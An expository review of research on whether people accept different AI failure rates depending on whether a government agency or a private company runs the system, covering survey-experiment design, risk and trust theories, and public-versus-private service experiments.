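# Whether people judge the same AI risk differently when a government or a company runs the system

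## What it means to judge the same AI risk differently

Governments and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) for many of the same jobs, such as deciding which claims for money to pay. Researchers in psychology, political science and public administration study whether people judge such a system differently depending on whether a government or a company runs it. The narrowest form of the question is whether people accept a failure rate from a public agency that they would reject from a company, or the reverse.

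Suppose a state benefits agency and a private insurer use the same AI system to screen disability claims of the same kind and size. In both cases, the system wrongly rejects 2 of every 100 valid claims. A person with a valid claim has the same chance of losing money she is owed, but she might judge the system differently depending on who runs it.

### Who runs the system, and who else is involved

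Several parties are involved in a system like this. The developer, here perhaps a software firm the claimant has never heard of, builds it. The operator runs it and decides how to use it, so the agency is the operator in the first year and the insurer is the operator in the second. The owner holds the legal rights to the system and may be the developer, the operator or someone else. The overseer sets rules for the operator and checks that it follows them. A change of operator often brings a change of overseer, because an insurance regulator oversees insurers, while courts, auditors and legislators oversee agencies.

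A study can vary any one of these roles, and a result about one is weak evidence about the others. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 14,239 respondents to choose between ways of regulating AI. Putting tech firms in charge of the regulation lowered a proposal's chance of selection by about 3 percentage points overall, by more than 4 points for AI in policing, and by almost nothing for AI in the workplace. This is evidence about who people want to oversee AI, and someone could want the state to write the rules but still prefer a company to run the system.

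Hybrid arrangements, in which public and private bodies share these roles, are harder to classify as government-run or company-run. One example is in Medicare, the US public health insurance programme for older and some disabled people. In January 2026 the agency that runs it, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), launched a six-state pilot called WISeR, in which private technology companies review doctors' requests to carry out certain procedures and apply Medicare's existing coverage rules. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*, a human clinician must review every refusal, patients keep their right to appeal, and CMS pays the companies a percentage of the savings from their reviews. CMS also audits the companies and can cut their pay or drop them for inaccurate decisions. An executive at one of the companies told Bloomberg Government that each company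 runs its own proprietary algorithm (*Medicare AI Pilot Program's Lack of Details Worries Critics*).

In WISeR, the government provides the money and sets the coverage rules, while private companies supply the software and do the day-to-day reviewing. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded in May 2026 that the notice launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, as Hanson reported in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* (2026). But CMS has acted as an overseer. In February it complained to the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, some for 23 days, when the limit was three. A survey could truthfully describe WISeR as Medicare's AI or as a contractor's AI, and I would be surprised if the two descriptions drew identical answers.

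WISeR also shows how a refusal rate can be mistaken for a failure rate. In Texas, the companies at first approved about 62% of requests, and approvals rose to 84% after a physician looked again, according to press figures in Georgetown CHIR's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Neither the 38% refused at first nor the 16% still refused after review is a failure rate in the sense of the 2% above, because some of those requests presumably deserved refusal. Counting the wrongful refusals would require checking the cases.

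### Five judgements that come apart

The claimant's answer depends on which judgment a researcher asks her to make. Her perceived risk is how likely, and how harmful, she thinks a wrongful rejection would be. Acceptance is her willingness to use the system or support its use. Her acceptable failure rate is the highest failure rate at which she would still accept it. Trust in the institution running the system is her willingness to rely on that institution because she expects it to be competent, well-meaning or both. Blame is the fault she assigns to the operator after something has gone wrong.

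*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI and found that researchers used "perception", "attitude", "acceptance" and "trust" interchangeably, although the words mean different things. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, but only about a tenth of the papers were specifically about trust. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes trust as a user's attitude towards a system. The user expects the system to help her in an uncertain situation, and she may misjudge how well it performs. The object of trust also varies, since a claimant can trust an agency in this sense but not the software it bought.

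People can accept an AI system without approving of it. In *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026), Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt surveyed 1,919 US job seekers. On a five-point scale, their intention to apply to employers that use AI in hiring averaged 3.24, while their belief that AI hiring is legitimate averaged 2.85. About 8% doubted its legitimacy but still meant to apply. People who need a job or a disability payment may put up with a system they think is wrong, so usage figures are a poor guide to what failure rate they find acceptable.

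People can trust one operator more than another and still blame it more when it fails. Trust is a prediction about how the operator will behave, whereas blame depends on what the operator owed the claimant and how far it could have prevented the harm. The claimant may trust the agency more because it exists to pay people like her, while she expects the insurer to look for reasons not to pay. If the agency then wrongly rejects her claim, she may also blame it more, because it broke a duty she took seriously, while the same mistake by the insurer would only confirm what she already thought. Finding that people blame the state more harshly for failures therefore does not show that they demand a lower failure rate from it beforehand.

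### The quantity in question

The operator effect is the change in a person's judgement that comes from changing only who runs the system. Each of the five judgements can have its own operator effect. The one at issue here is the effect on the acceptable failure rate:

D = F(public) − F(private)

F(public) is the highest failure rate a person accepts when a government runs an AI system, and F(private) is the highest rate she accepts when a company runs it. The system, the task and the harm from each error are the same in both cases. The difference, D = F(public) − F(private), is positive if she is more lenient towards the government and negative if she is stricter with it.

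Suppose the claimant would tolerate up to 3 wrongful rejections per 100 valid claims from the agency but only 1 per 100 from the insurer, so D is +2 percentage points. At the system's actual rate of 2%, she accepts it from the agency but not from the insurer. At 0.5% she would accept it from both, and at 5% from neither. An experiment that showed her only the 5% version would detect no difference in acceptance, even though her limits differ. A study that never states a rate may find that she prefers one operator, but it cannot determine her limits.

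### How the experiments work

Most of the relevant evidence comes from survey experiments. In a vignette experiment, randomly chosen groups read versions of a short case that differ in one or a few details, such as "a state agency" in one and "an insurance company" in the other. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so a difference in their answers reflects the effect of the wording plus some random noise (EGAP, *10 Things to Know About Survey Experiments*). A conjoint experiment varies many features at once. Respondents typically see a table of two options, with the features of each drawn at random, and choose one or rate both. Bansak and Paulson (2024), in *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers*, used this method because it lets researchers compare the influence of several features. Researchers usually report how much a feature changes,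 on average, the probability that respondents choose an option. A minority with strong views can move this average, so even if "run by a state agency" raised the probability by 10 points, most people might not prefer the agency. A forced choice between two systems also does not show whether the respondent finds either of them acceptable.

### When the label changes the risk

A second claimant would accept a wrongful rejection rate of up to 3%, whoever runs the system. She reads that the insurer's rate is 2% but believes it is 4%. She therefore refuses the insurer's system and accepts the agency's, as the first claimant did. But her D is zero, because she applies one standard to what she believes are two different risks.

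Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018) formalized this problem in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*. An experiment has information equivalence when its different wordings leave respondents with the same beliefs about the background. In symbols, B(Z=1) = B(Z=0) for every respondent, where Z is the wording a respondent sees and B is what she believes about the background. Random assignment makes the groups of respondents alike, but it does not ensure information equivalence, because respondents fill in unstated details from what they know of the world, and they fill them in differently for different labels.

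Dafoe and colleagues showed how much a label can shift people's other beliefs in a survey of 3,080 Americans about a country developing nuclear weapons. Respondents read that the country either was or was not a democracy, then answered questions about ten of its other traits as of ten years earlier, including its region, wealth, religion and trade with the United States. In the basic version, the label shifted beliefs about all ten. Asking people to think of the case in the abstract barely reduced these effects. Stating the country's trade and alliances narrowed the gaps on those traits and closely related ones, but left the rest about as wide as before. The best results came from a story in which chance decided whether the country remained a democracy. A gunman shot the president, who either survived, and democracy continued, or died, and the army took over. Every version of the study led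 to the same broad conclusion, that Americans are less willing to attack a democracy, so a failure of information equivalence makes a result hard to interpret but does not always make it wrong.

Readers who see that an "insurer" runs an AI system may suppose that the true failure rate is higher than the stated one, that the company profits from rejections, or that appeals are futile. Readers who see "agency" may imagine old software and a year's wait for a hearing. Some of these guesses would be reasonable, since WISeR's contractors do earn more when Medicare pays less.

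Showing people a system's failure rate also does not guarantee that they will judge its risk by that rate alone. Bansak and Paulson showed about 9,000 people error rates for decision-makers in bail or bank loan cases and asked them to compare the decision-makers. The study compared humans with algorithms, not public with private operators, but the same difficulty applies. When a human faced an algorithm in the bail cases, respondents chose the human 7.6 percentage points more often, although the error rates for both came from the same distributions. They also rated the human's performance as better, although the study was designed so that it was not. Those who believed that humans do better in the real world, on both fairness and crime, chose the human 63% of the time, and those who believed the same of algorithms chose the algorithm 56% of the time. The study did not assign these beliefs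 at random, so they may accompany the preference without causing it. Still, one would expect this pattern if respondents only partly trusted the error rates they were shown.

It is hard to decide what to hold fixed in the comparison. The failure rate and the harm have to match, or the risk is not the same. The chance of redress probably has to match too, because an error reversed on appeal within a week harms the claimant less than one that stands. The profit motive does not have to match, because it is a large part of what defines a company, and an experiment that removed it from readers' minds would compare the agency with an unusual sort of insurer. If people apply a stricter limit to the insurer because it gains from their losses, that looks like a genuine operator effect, though whether they are right to do so is a moral question. A stricter limit based on the belief that the insurer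 makes more mistakes reflects a difference in perceived risk instead.

### An experiment that would answer the question

The ideal study crosses the operator with several stated failure rates. Each respondent reads about one operator and one rate, and the developer, the task, the overseer and the appeal process stay the same throughout. She then says whether she would accept the system. The results might look like this, with every number invented:

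| Stated failure rate | Accept it from the agency | Accept it from the insurer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 85% | 80% |
| 1% | 78% | 65% |
| 2% | 62% | 45% |
| 4% | 42% | 28% |
| 8% | 20% | 15% |

Drawing a straight line between neighbouring rows, acceptance of the agency's system falls to one half at a failure rate of about 3.2%, and acceptance of the insurer's at about 1.75%. The typical limit is thus roughly 1.5 points higher for the agency. A study with only the top or bottom row would have found a gap of 5 points in acceptance and might have dismissed it. (Researchers can also convert a preference for an operator into an equivalent gain in accuracy, a calculation with assumptions of its own.)

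Wang and colleagues used a design close to this one to study a related question. Their job seekers chose between hiring systems that wrongly rejected 10%, 20% or 30% of qualified applicants, and in which either the AI decided alone or a human took part. Crossing the two features let the researchers test whether the preference for human involvement depended on the error rate. Human involvement raised the probability that job seekers chose a system by 0.285 at 10% error, 0.289 at 20% and 0.239 at 30%. Because a statistically insignificant difference is not evidence of no difference, the researchers also set a threshold in advance for a negligible change, 0.05 on the same scale. Replacing "human" and "AI alone" with "state agency" and "company", and adding a plain question about whether each system is acceptable, would produce most of the ideal study.

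A check on whether respondents believe the stated error rate would still be missing. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 92% of respondents correctly recalled that the error rate had varied, which shows that they noticed the numbers but not that they believed them. The researchers suggest that applicants may have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system made fewer errors than the displayed rate. It would help to ask respondents how many of 100 valid claims they think the system would really reject. They should also say what they think the operator is trying to achieve and how likely an appeal is to succeed.

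The story can also give readers less reason to think that the operators work in different kinds of places or with different tools. For example, it could say that a state has one piece of claims software and draws lots, at even odds, to decide whether the agency or the insurer will run it in each district. Dafoe and colleagues found that even a lottery did not fully equalise beliefs in an experiment about workplace childcare, possibly because the text left out the odds of winning. A lottery also would not stop readers from thinking that insurers tamper with their software. If their answers show that they do think so, analysts can try to adjust for it statistically, but that requires assumptions about why people hold their beliefs, and those assumptions are usually harder to test than information equivalence.

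## What theories of risk and trust predict

Long before anyone could run such an experiment on AI, engineers and psychologists asked why people accept some dangers and refuse others. Few of them set out to compare governments with companies, so most of this section's predictions about operators are inferences from more general theories. The oldest theory, Chauncey Starr's, is about the accident rates people accept. The others mostly explain perceived risk, trust or general support for a technology, and they bear on the acceptable failure rate only indirectly.

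### Voluntary and imposed risks

In 1969 Starr, an American engineer, compared the death rates of activities such as driving and flying with the monetary value of their benefits. He assumed that accident records show which risks a society accepts, an approach called revealed preference. He concluded that the public accepts voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times greater than involuntary ones, and that the acceptable risk rises with about the cube of the benefit. The reasoning behind the first claim is that people who choose an activity can weigh its dangers against its benefits and stop if it is no longer worth the risk, so they want a larger margin of safety when someone else chooses for them.

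Under Starr's theory, people's tolerance for an operator's errors depends on whether they can avoid the operator. A disability claimant cannot take her claim to a rival state agency, but she may have picked her insurer. If so, she should tolerate fewer errors from the agency than from the insurer, which makes D negative. The prediction reverses if her employer picked the insurer, or if a company's driverless cars use the street where she walks. If she has the same choice with both operators, the theory predicts no difference.

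The figure of 1,000 has much less support than the idea behind it. Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, fitted new curves to Starr's data and found that acceptable risk rose with about the 1.8th power of the benefit for voluntary activities and about the sixth power for involuntary ones. A tenfold rise in benefit therefore changes the ratio of acceptable voluntary to involuntary risk by a factor of more than 10,000, so no single number can describe it. The involuntary curve also rested on only four points, and Starr had placed one of them, natural hazards, arbitrarily because he had assigned it no benefit. He valued electricity at about $1,000 per person a year, but Otway and Cohen considered $100 just as defensible. They still thought that personal control and the chance to avoid exposure matter to people.

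They also doubted that accident records reveal preferences at all, because people often don't know what risks they are taking and have other reasons for taking them. For example, Americans drove more as cars became safer, but their incomes were also rising, which could also explain the increase.

### Dread, control and familiarity

From the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people directly to rate dozens of hazards, from bicycles to nuclear power, on traits such as how new each one was and how much control they had over it. Most of the traits fell into two clusters. "Dread" covers hazards that feel uncontrollable, could kill many people at once, fall on people who did not choose them, or harm some people for the benefit of others. "Unknown" covers hazards that are new, invisible or slow to show their effects. Dread better predicted how risky people thought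 a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it. Two technologies with the same expected number of deaths could therefore get very different risk ratings.

On this account, a change of operator matters only if it changes those impressions, and it could make the risk seem greater or smaller. A national benefits agency might run one system for the whole country, so a single fault would reach everyone, and claimants could not opt out. This would make a company's system seem less risky. But a company keeps the profits while claimants bear the errors, which makes the risk seem less fair, and its software may be a trade secret, which makes the risk seem less familiar. The theory does not predict the net effect. It does suggest that the operator would matter less in an experiment that gives both systems the same reach, profits and openness than in one that leaves readers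 to imagine these things.

### Trust, benefit and risk

The Swiss psychologist Michael Siegrist put the operator closer to the centre. Most people cannot check a complex technology for themselves, so they lean on what they think of the institutions behind it. In the model that Siegrist (2000), in *The Influence of Trust and Perceptions of Risks and Benefits*, tested on gene technology, trust in the institutions using the technology raises its perceived benefit and lowers its perceived risk. Benefit and risk then determine acceptance. Trust has no separate path to acceptance, so its total effect is the sum of two products:

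effect of trust on acceptance = (trust → benefit × benefit → acceptance) + (trust → risk × risk → acceptance)

A recent study gives a sense of the size of the first link in each product. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, asked 1,070 people, mostly students and paid online participants, about 33 hazards. When a person's trust in the authorities regulating a hazard was one standard deviation higher, she rated its benefit about 0.16 standard deviations higher and its risk about 0.16 lower. Suppose, as an invented figure, that benefit and risk each move acceptance by half a standard deviation. The total is then (0.16 × 0.5) + (−0.16 × −0.5) = 0.16. That would carry someone from the middle of the population to about the 56th percentile of acceptance, which is a real difference but a small one. (The question was about regulators,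 so trust in an operator might count for more.)

Siegrist's model predicts that people will judge whichever operator they trust less more harshly, but not whether that will be the government or the company. Because trust affects their judgement through perceived risk and benefit, the claimant's limit could still be the same for both operators.

In a 2000 study of 90 students, Siegrist and George Cvetkovich found that trust was linked to perceived risk only for hazards people felt they knew little about. If so, who operates an AI system would matter most to people who feel they know little about it. But when Pauer and colleagues repeated the study with their much larger sample, the link was slightly stronger among people who felt they knew more (−0.18, against −0.15 among those who felt they knew less).

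Control explained the results better, although this analysis was not planned in advance. Trust mattered a little more when people felt they had less personal control over the hazard than they wanted. *Trust is good, control is better* reported the same pattern in three earlier surveys with 1,938 respondents, on COVID-19, climate change and farm animals, for belief in the government's good intentions but not for trust in anyone else. If this carries over to AI, a claimant who cannot avoid the system will consider closely whether the state means well, and whether she likes the company may matter less.

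### Shared values and past performance

To explain where trust comes from, Siegrist, Cvetkovich and Timothy Earle argued that people trust those who seem to share the values that matter in the case at hand. *Salient Value Similarity, Social Trust, and Risk/Benefit Perception* tested this idea by asking students at the University of Zürich about pesticides, nuclear power and artificial sweetener. Their answers fitted the proposed model well, in which shared values affect trust and trust affects perceived risk and benefit. People who see great benefit in a technology usually see little risk in it, and this link weakened once the analysis took trust into account.

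If people trust operators that seem to share their values, the operator effect should run in different directions for different people. A claimant who thinks disability insurance exists to help people in trouble may see her values in the government agency, and so be stricter with a private insurer. A taxpayer who worries mainly about fraud may see his values in the insurer and be stricter with the agency. If a sample contains equal numbers of each, the average effect could be zero even though almost everyone in it cares who runs the system.

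Earle, Siegrist and Heinz Gutscher later separated trust, which rests on similar values, from confidence, which rests on performance, in *Test of a Trust and Confidence Model* (2003). Either can lead people to cooperate with an institution. A person can think an insurer's software works very well and still dislike the insurer's purpose in using it. A stated failure rate is information about performance, so it should make people's confidence in a government and a company more similar but affect their trust much less. If people in an experiment are given the failure rate and still judge the risk differently depending on the operator, the difference should come mainly from judgements about values.

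In a later version of the theory, the Trust, Confidence and Cooperation model, the link between trust and perceived risk depends on how morally important people think the issue is. So whether a government or a company runs an AI should affect perceived risk more if the AI decides disability claims than if it sorts post, even at the same error rate.

### How trust is lost

Slovic argued in 1993 that trust is much easier to destroy than to create. Bad events are more visible than good ones. An accident, for example, happens on a particular day, so it is easier to notice than a year without accidents. People also tend to find bad news more believable. *Trust, the asymmetry principle, and the role of prior beliefs* (Poortinga and Pidgeon, 2004) recounts that in Slovic's research on nuclear energy, negative events affected people's reported trust far more than positive events did.

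An operator that people trust more can lose more trust. Suppose a claimant's trust starts at 6 out of 10 for the agency and 3 for the insurer, and a scandal at either one lowers its score by a third. The agency falls by 2 points to 4, and the insurer falls by 1 point to 2. People would then seem to judge the agency more harshly in a study that measured the drop, but the insurer more harshly in one that measured trust afterwards. The agency could also lose more trust because auditors and legislators tend to examine public agencies in the open.

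Prior beliefs complicate this asymmetry, as Poortinga and Pidgeon's title suggests. Someone who already thinks that insurers cheat may take one wrongful rejection as proof, but blame bad luck when the agency makes the same error. The more trusted operator would then be partly protected from the effects of a first failure, and the asymmetry would mainly affect the operator that people already distrusted.

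### The bungling agency and the greedy company

A familiar stereotype casts public bodies as well-meaning but ineffective, and companies as effective but self-interested. Experiments on services without AI have tested the part about public bodies. Combined with the distinction between intentions and competence, the stereotype implies that the cause of an error matters as much to people's judgments as who runs the system.

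A claimant might have a limit of 3% for either operator of the claims system, whose stated error rate is 2%. She first reads that the errors come from badly kept medical records. She thinks the agency will keep worse records than the insurer, so she estimates the agency's true error rate at 4% and refuses its system. She then reads a different version in which the errors come from a setting that makes the software reject borderline claims to save money. She suspects the insurer of turning that setting up, so she estimates the insurer's rate at 4% and refuses its system instead. Her D is zero in both cases because only her estimate of the risk has changed. It would become positive if she also thought that an error made for profit wrongs her more than an honest mistake does, and lowered her limit for the insurer for that reason.

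If participants aren't told what causes the risk, two opposite effects may therefore nearly cancel out, and the experiment will show little difference between government and company. Participants who read only about cost-cutting will probably judge the government more favourably, while those who read only about outdated computers will judge the company more favourably.

The two halves of the stereotype may not affect trust equally. *When does competence matter* (Zheng et al., 2023) reports four experiments in which competence raised trust more when paired with good character. That seems right for the insurer, since its efficiency does little to reassure people if it is trying not to pay claims. The effect of competence depended less on character when outside rules limited the damage that bad behaviour could do. A strong regulator and a quick appeal should then help the company more than the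 agency, because they make the company's motives less important.

### Whether trust comes before acceptance

The predictions based on trust all depend on trust shaping people's view of the technology, but their view of the technology may instead shape their trust. A person who likes genetically modified (GM) food has a reason to think well of the companies that make it and the officials who approve it. Her trust, low estimate of the risk and acceptance of the food could all come from one general feeling about it, and would then correlate even if trust had no effect on the other two.

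Poortinga and Pidgeon (2005), in *Trust in Risk Regulation*, compared the two accounts using three sets of data on British attitudes to GM food. They concluded that trust reflected how acceptable people found the food, and that general good or bad feeling accounted for much of the variation in perceived risk, benefit, trust and acceptability. On this account, the claimant's view of the AI system depends mostly on what she thinks of AI, so changing the operator should have little effect on it.

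An experiment by Frewer, Scholderer and Bredahl (2003), reported in *Communicating about the Risks and Benefits of Genetically Modified Foods*, had a similar result. They gave 1,405 consumers in four European countries information about genetically modified beer or yoghurt, attributed to an industry association, a consumer organisation or a government source. Neither the information nor its stated source changed people's attitudes much, and their existing attitudes appeared to drive their trust in the source. This is better evidence than another survey, but it concerns who vouches for a product, and people might still care whether a government or a company makes it.

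The best evidence that trust shapes responses to risk comes from a study cited by Pauer and colleagues, in which people's trust in experts and decision-makers, measured five months before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, predicted their responses to the risk afterwards. Trust formed after the accident cannot explain this result, but an older liking for nuclear power could, since it might have produced both the early trust and the later calm. In the review *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) acknowledged that most studies in the field are surveys, which provide little evidence about causes, and that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the group of people.

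For GM food, the objection looks stronger than Siegrist's original model. It does not settle whether the operator affects acceptance, because researchers can assign the operator at random, which they cannot do with trust. If acceptance changes when only the operator changes, a general attitude to the technology cannot be the only cause. Such a result would still not show whether the operator affected acceptance through trust or through something else, such as the lack of an alternative.

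### Trust in governments, companies and AI

These theories grew out of research on nuclear power, food and chemicals, and the evidence on AI supports them only in part. In a 2018 survey of 2,000 Americans, Zhang and Dafoe (2020), in *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that trust in corporate or government bodies to develop AI did not predict support for developing it, in contrast with earlier findings on GM food and nanotechnology. Both coefficients were close to zero (−0.02 and −0.01, with standard errors of 0.03). But the outcome was support for AI in general, and someone may support developing AI while opposing a particular operator's use of it.

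Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, tested in more detail whether trust in government, trust in AI companies and trust in AI itself are separate attitudes. They used the Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey of 1,099 US adults from mid-2023. If the three were a single attitude, switching the operator from a government to a company could hardly change people's risk judgments through trust. The correlations were 0.50 between government and industry, 0.39 between government and AI, and 0.67 between industry and AI, all well below the 0.90 that the researchers took as a sign of a single attitude. Short questionnaires measure attitudes imprecisely, which lowers the correlations, but the usual correction raises these only to about 0.72, 0.51 and 0.81.

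Part of the separation between trust in government and trust in companies comes from the questions used to measure them. The government scale combined a plain question about trust with two about whether governments have the power to regulate AI. The company scale included a question about whether the creators of large language models put safety over profits. When trust in government is measured by the plain question alone, its correlation with trust in companies rises from 0.50 to 0.68. The two kinds of trust are distinct, but people who trust one institution tend to trust the other, and asking about governments' power but companies' motives exaggerates the difference.

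The two kinds of trust also predicted different policy views. Among people with similar backgrounds and similar levels of other kinds of trust, one standard deviation more trust in government went with 0.23 standard deviations more support for slowing AI down, while the same increase in industry trust went with 0.27 less. Without these adjustments, people who reported more trust in governments on the plain question tended to support a slowdown less (a correlation of −0.28), presumably because they also tend to trust companies and AI.

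When Bullock and colleagues then added perceived risk to the analysis, the link between trust in industry and opposition to banning advanced AI disappeared, and the link with opposition to a slowdown roughly halved. Siegrist's model predicts this pattern if trust in companies increases opposition to these restrictions by making AI seem less dangerous. The same pattern would appear if people trust AI companies because they already think AI is harmless, and a single survey cannot distinguish between these explanations.

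The survey covered governments as overseers and companies as developers, but neither as operators of AI systems. Its results therefore don't show whether people would tolerate more errors from a government or a company. They do support the assumption, which several of the predictions require, that people can trust the state and the AI industry to different degrees.

| Theory | Operator judged more harshly | When |
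|---|---|---|
| Voluntary and imposed risk (Starr) | The one people cannot avoid, often the state | One operator leaves less choice than the other |
| Dread and familiarity (Slovic) | The one whose system seems more catastrophic, unfair or strange | The label changes those impressions |
| Trust model (Siegrist) | The less trusted one | Trust shapes perceived risk and benefit |
| Value similarity | The state for some people, the company for others | The issue matters morally |
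| Trust and confidence | The one whose values people doubt | Both have the same known failure rate |
| Trust is easily lost (Slovic) | The more trusted one, measured by the fall in trust | After a publicised failure |
| Stereotype of the two sectors | The state for incompetence, the company for greed | People know or guess the cause of the error |
| Trust follows acceptance | Neither, or only slightly | Attitudes to AI itself dominate |

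## Experiments on public and private services without AI

Public administration researchers test the stereotype that government agencies are incompetent by describing an invented hospital, nursing home or bus company, changing only whether it is public or private, and asking people to rate it. Most of these experiments measure how well people think the provider performs, which corresponds to perceived risk in the claimant's case. A few measure willingness to use the provider, or blame after a failure. None of the experiments below measures the highest failure rate people would accept, so they provide only indirect evidence about D.

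### Efficiency and fairness

Hvidman and Andersen (2016), in *Perceptions of Public and Private Performance*, gave Danish students a description of a hospital with modern equipment and highly professional staff. Students who read that the hospital was public thought it was less efficient and more burdened by red tape than students who read that it was private, but they did not think it cared less about its patients. Hvidman (2019), in *Citizens' Evaluations of the Public Sector*, then ran two larger experiments on representative samples of Danes. In the experiment on home care for elderly people, respondents given identical information rated a public provider as less effective but more equitable than a private one.

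If the same beliefs extend to claims software, people will expect the agency to make more errors and the insurer to spread its errors less evenly. An average wrongful rejection rate of 2% could mean 1% for 80% of claimants and 6% for the rest. An experiment that states only the average leaves respondents to guess the spread, and their guesses may favour the agency.

Studies of the US Postal Service also provide evidence of a bias against the public sector. *Sector Bias and the Credibility of Performance Information* (Meier, Song and colleagues, 2022) describes a 2015 study by John Marvel in which Americans expected the Postal Service to perform worse than its private counterparts, and good news about its performance did not override this expectation. *Unconscious Bias in Citizens' Evaluations of Public Sector Performance* (Marvel, 2016) reports three further experiments, which used a test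 that infers attitudes from how quickly people pair words. People with a stronger unconscious bias against the public sector rated the Postal Service lower, and good news improved their ratings only briefly. *A replication of "unconscious bias in citizens' evaluations of public sector performance"* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues) confirmed the negative effect of the bias among 1,410 people in China.

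Marvel's later experiments are weaker evidence of an operator effect than the hospital experiment, because researchers cannot randomly assign people's attitudes and the Postal Service has a real record that people may know. But they suggest that any study that states a failure rate may measure only a temporary effect. A claimant might accept an agency's system just after reading that it rejects 2% of valid claims, then return to her old opinion of the agency within weeks.

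### The same hospital in another country

In *Perceptual Bias and Public Programs*, Meier, Johnson and An (2019) repeated the Danish hospital experiment twice in the United States, once with adults and once with students. Neither group rated the public hospital worse. The researchers had expected a stronger bias than in Denmark because hostility to government is more common in American politics.

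One explanation is that Americans are used to a mix of public, nonprofit and for-profit hospitals and often cannot tell which kind they are in, whereas nearly all Danish hospital beds are public. The label may also bring different hospitals to mind. A Dane who reads "private hospital" could picture a small clinic that does planned operations on fairly healthy patients, which might well be more efficient. That would be a failure of information equivalence, as in the experiment on democracies and nuclear weapons. It is hard to tell these explanations apart with only two countries, but the American results count against the idea that the word "public" triggers the same bias everywhere.

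### When people know how well the provider performs

The experiments closest to the question vary both the operator and its performance. One is *Are Citizens More Negative About Failing Service Delivery by Public Than Private Organizations?* (van den Bekerom, van der Voet and Christensen, 2020), which surveyed 2,623 Dutch people about an invented provider of local transport, ambulances or public-order services. The provider was either part of the municipality or a private company under contract to it. Some respondents read that a regulator had ranked the provider 17th out of 100 similar providers, some read that it ranked 83rd, and the rest saw no ranking.

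Averaged over all three groups, the operator made no detectable difference to ratings of effectiveness, efficiency, equity or responsiveness. The ranking mattered much more. Being ranked 83rd lowered ratings of effectiveness by 0.60 points on a six-point scale compared with no ranking, while being ranked 17th raised them by only 0.08.

The researchers concluded that people punish public providers more severely for poor performance. Their regression coefficients give the following gaps between the public and the private provider, where a positive number means that people rated the public one higher:

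| Rating | No ranking | Ranked 17th | Ranked 83rd |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness | +0.07 | −0.05 | −0.10 |
| Efficiency | +0.10 | −0.08 | −0.17 |
| Equity | +0.13 | −0.01 | −0.06 |
| Responsiveness | +0.11 | −0.04 | −0.01 |

A low ranking lowered people's ratings of the public provider more than their ratings of the private one. On efficiency, the drop was 0.41 points for the public provider and 0.14 for the private one. But the public provider started slightly ahead, so people rated the two poor performers similarly, except perhaps on efficiency. A good ranking also erased the public provider's lead, which is odd if the larger drop comes from people judging public failure especially harshly. Only the extra drop on efficiency is statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The extra drops on effectiveness and equity are significant at the looser 10% level, and the one on responsiveness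 is not significant at either.

The true effects could be larger than these numbers, because many respondents missed the label, which therefore could not affect their judgement. When asked afterwards whether the organisation was public or private, 56% answered correctly, 14% answered wrongly and 29% did not know.

Meier and colleagues used a simpler measure of performance. About 1,600 Americans read about a nursing home that belonged to a county government, a nonprofit or a for-profit company, and that had two, three or four stars out of five. Respondents rated the home's performance and said how comfortable they would be placing a relative there, which is close to a measure of acceptance.

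Participants rated the government home no differently from the for-profit one. They preferred the nonprofit home to the for-profit one by about an eighth of a standard deviation on efficiency and a fifth on comfort. One extra star raised comfort by at least half a standard deviation, so nonprofit ownership was worth at most about 0.4 of a star. Government ownership was worth at most 0.15 of a star, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A conversion like this could turn a preference for an operator into an estimate of D, but it is not known how many extra deaths or falls a star represents.

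Meier and colleagues also conclude that differences between the sectors disappear once people see clear ratings. But every respondent saw a rating, so the study had no comparison group without one. It is safer to conclude that an extra star helped all three kinds of home about equally. The preference for nonprofit homes may also partly reflect knowledge rather than prejudice, since research has found worse care in for-profit homes, and the preference was slightly stronger among people whose families had used one.

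The experiment also varied who awarded the stars. People found a rating from CMS or an invented nursing home association more credible than one based on customer reviews collected by Google. The source did not change how much each star affected people's comfort, but the effect was 27% larger among people whose belief in the rating was one standard deviation higher. This is only a correlation, because the researchers did not assign these beliefs, but it is another reason to check whether people believe a stated failure rate.

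Quality also mattered most in an experiment on schools and health care in six Latin American countries. In *Social Preferences for Public Provision of Services*, Bejarano, Busso and Santos found that people were roughly twice as likely to choose a private provider when the quality of the public one fell from 80% to 20%. People with more trust in institutions were less likely to switch.

### People who already prefer one sector

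The average effect in the Dutch survey was near zero, but the effect varied with which type of provider respondents preferred. Of the respondents, 57% thought a public body should run the service they had read about, 17% wanted a private company and the rest had no preference. Those who wanted a company rated the public provider about 0.2 points lower than the private one on effectiveness and efficiency. Those who wanted a public body rated the public provider about 0.1 points higher on equity and responsiveness. The value-similarity theory predicts this pattern, but so does a simpler account in which people interpret whatever they read as support for what they already think.

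Van den Bekerom and colleagues also offer thin evidence that the harsher punishment of public failure is concentrated among people who prefer private provision. The effect was statistically significant in that group and not in the other, but direct tests found no significant difference between the groups on any of the four ratings. The researchers also asked about preferences after participants had read the description, and reading about a public provider had made people slightly more likely to favour public provision (60%, against 55%).

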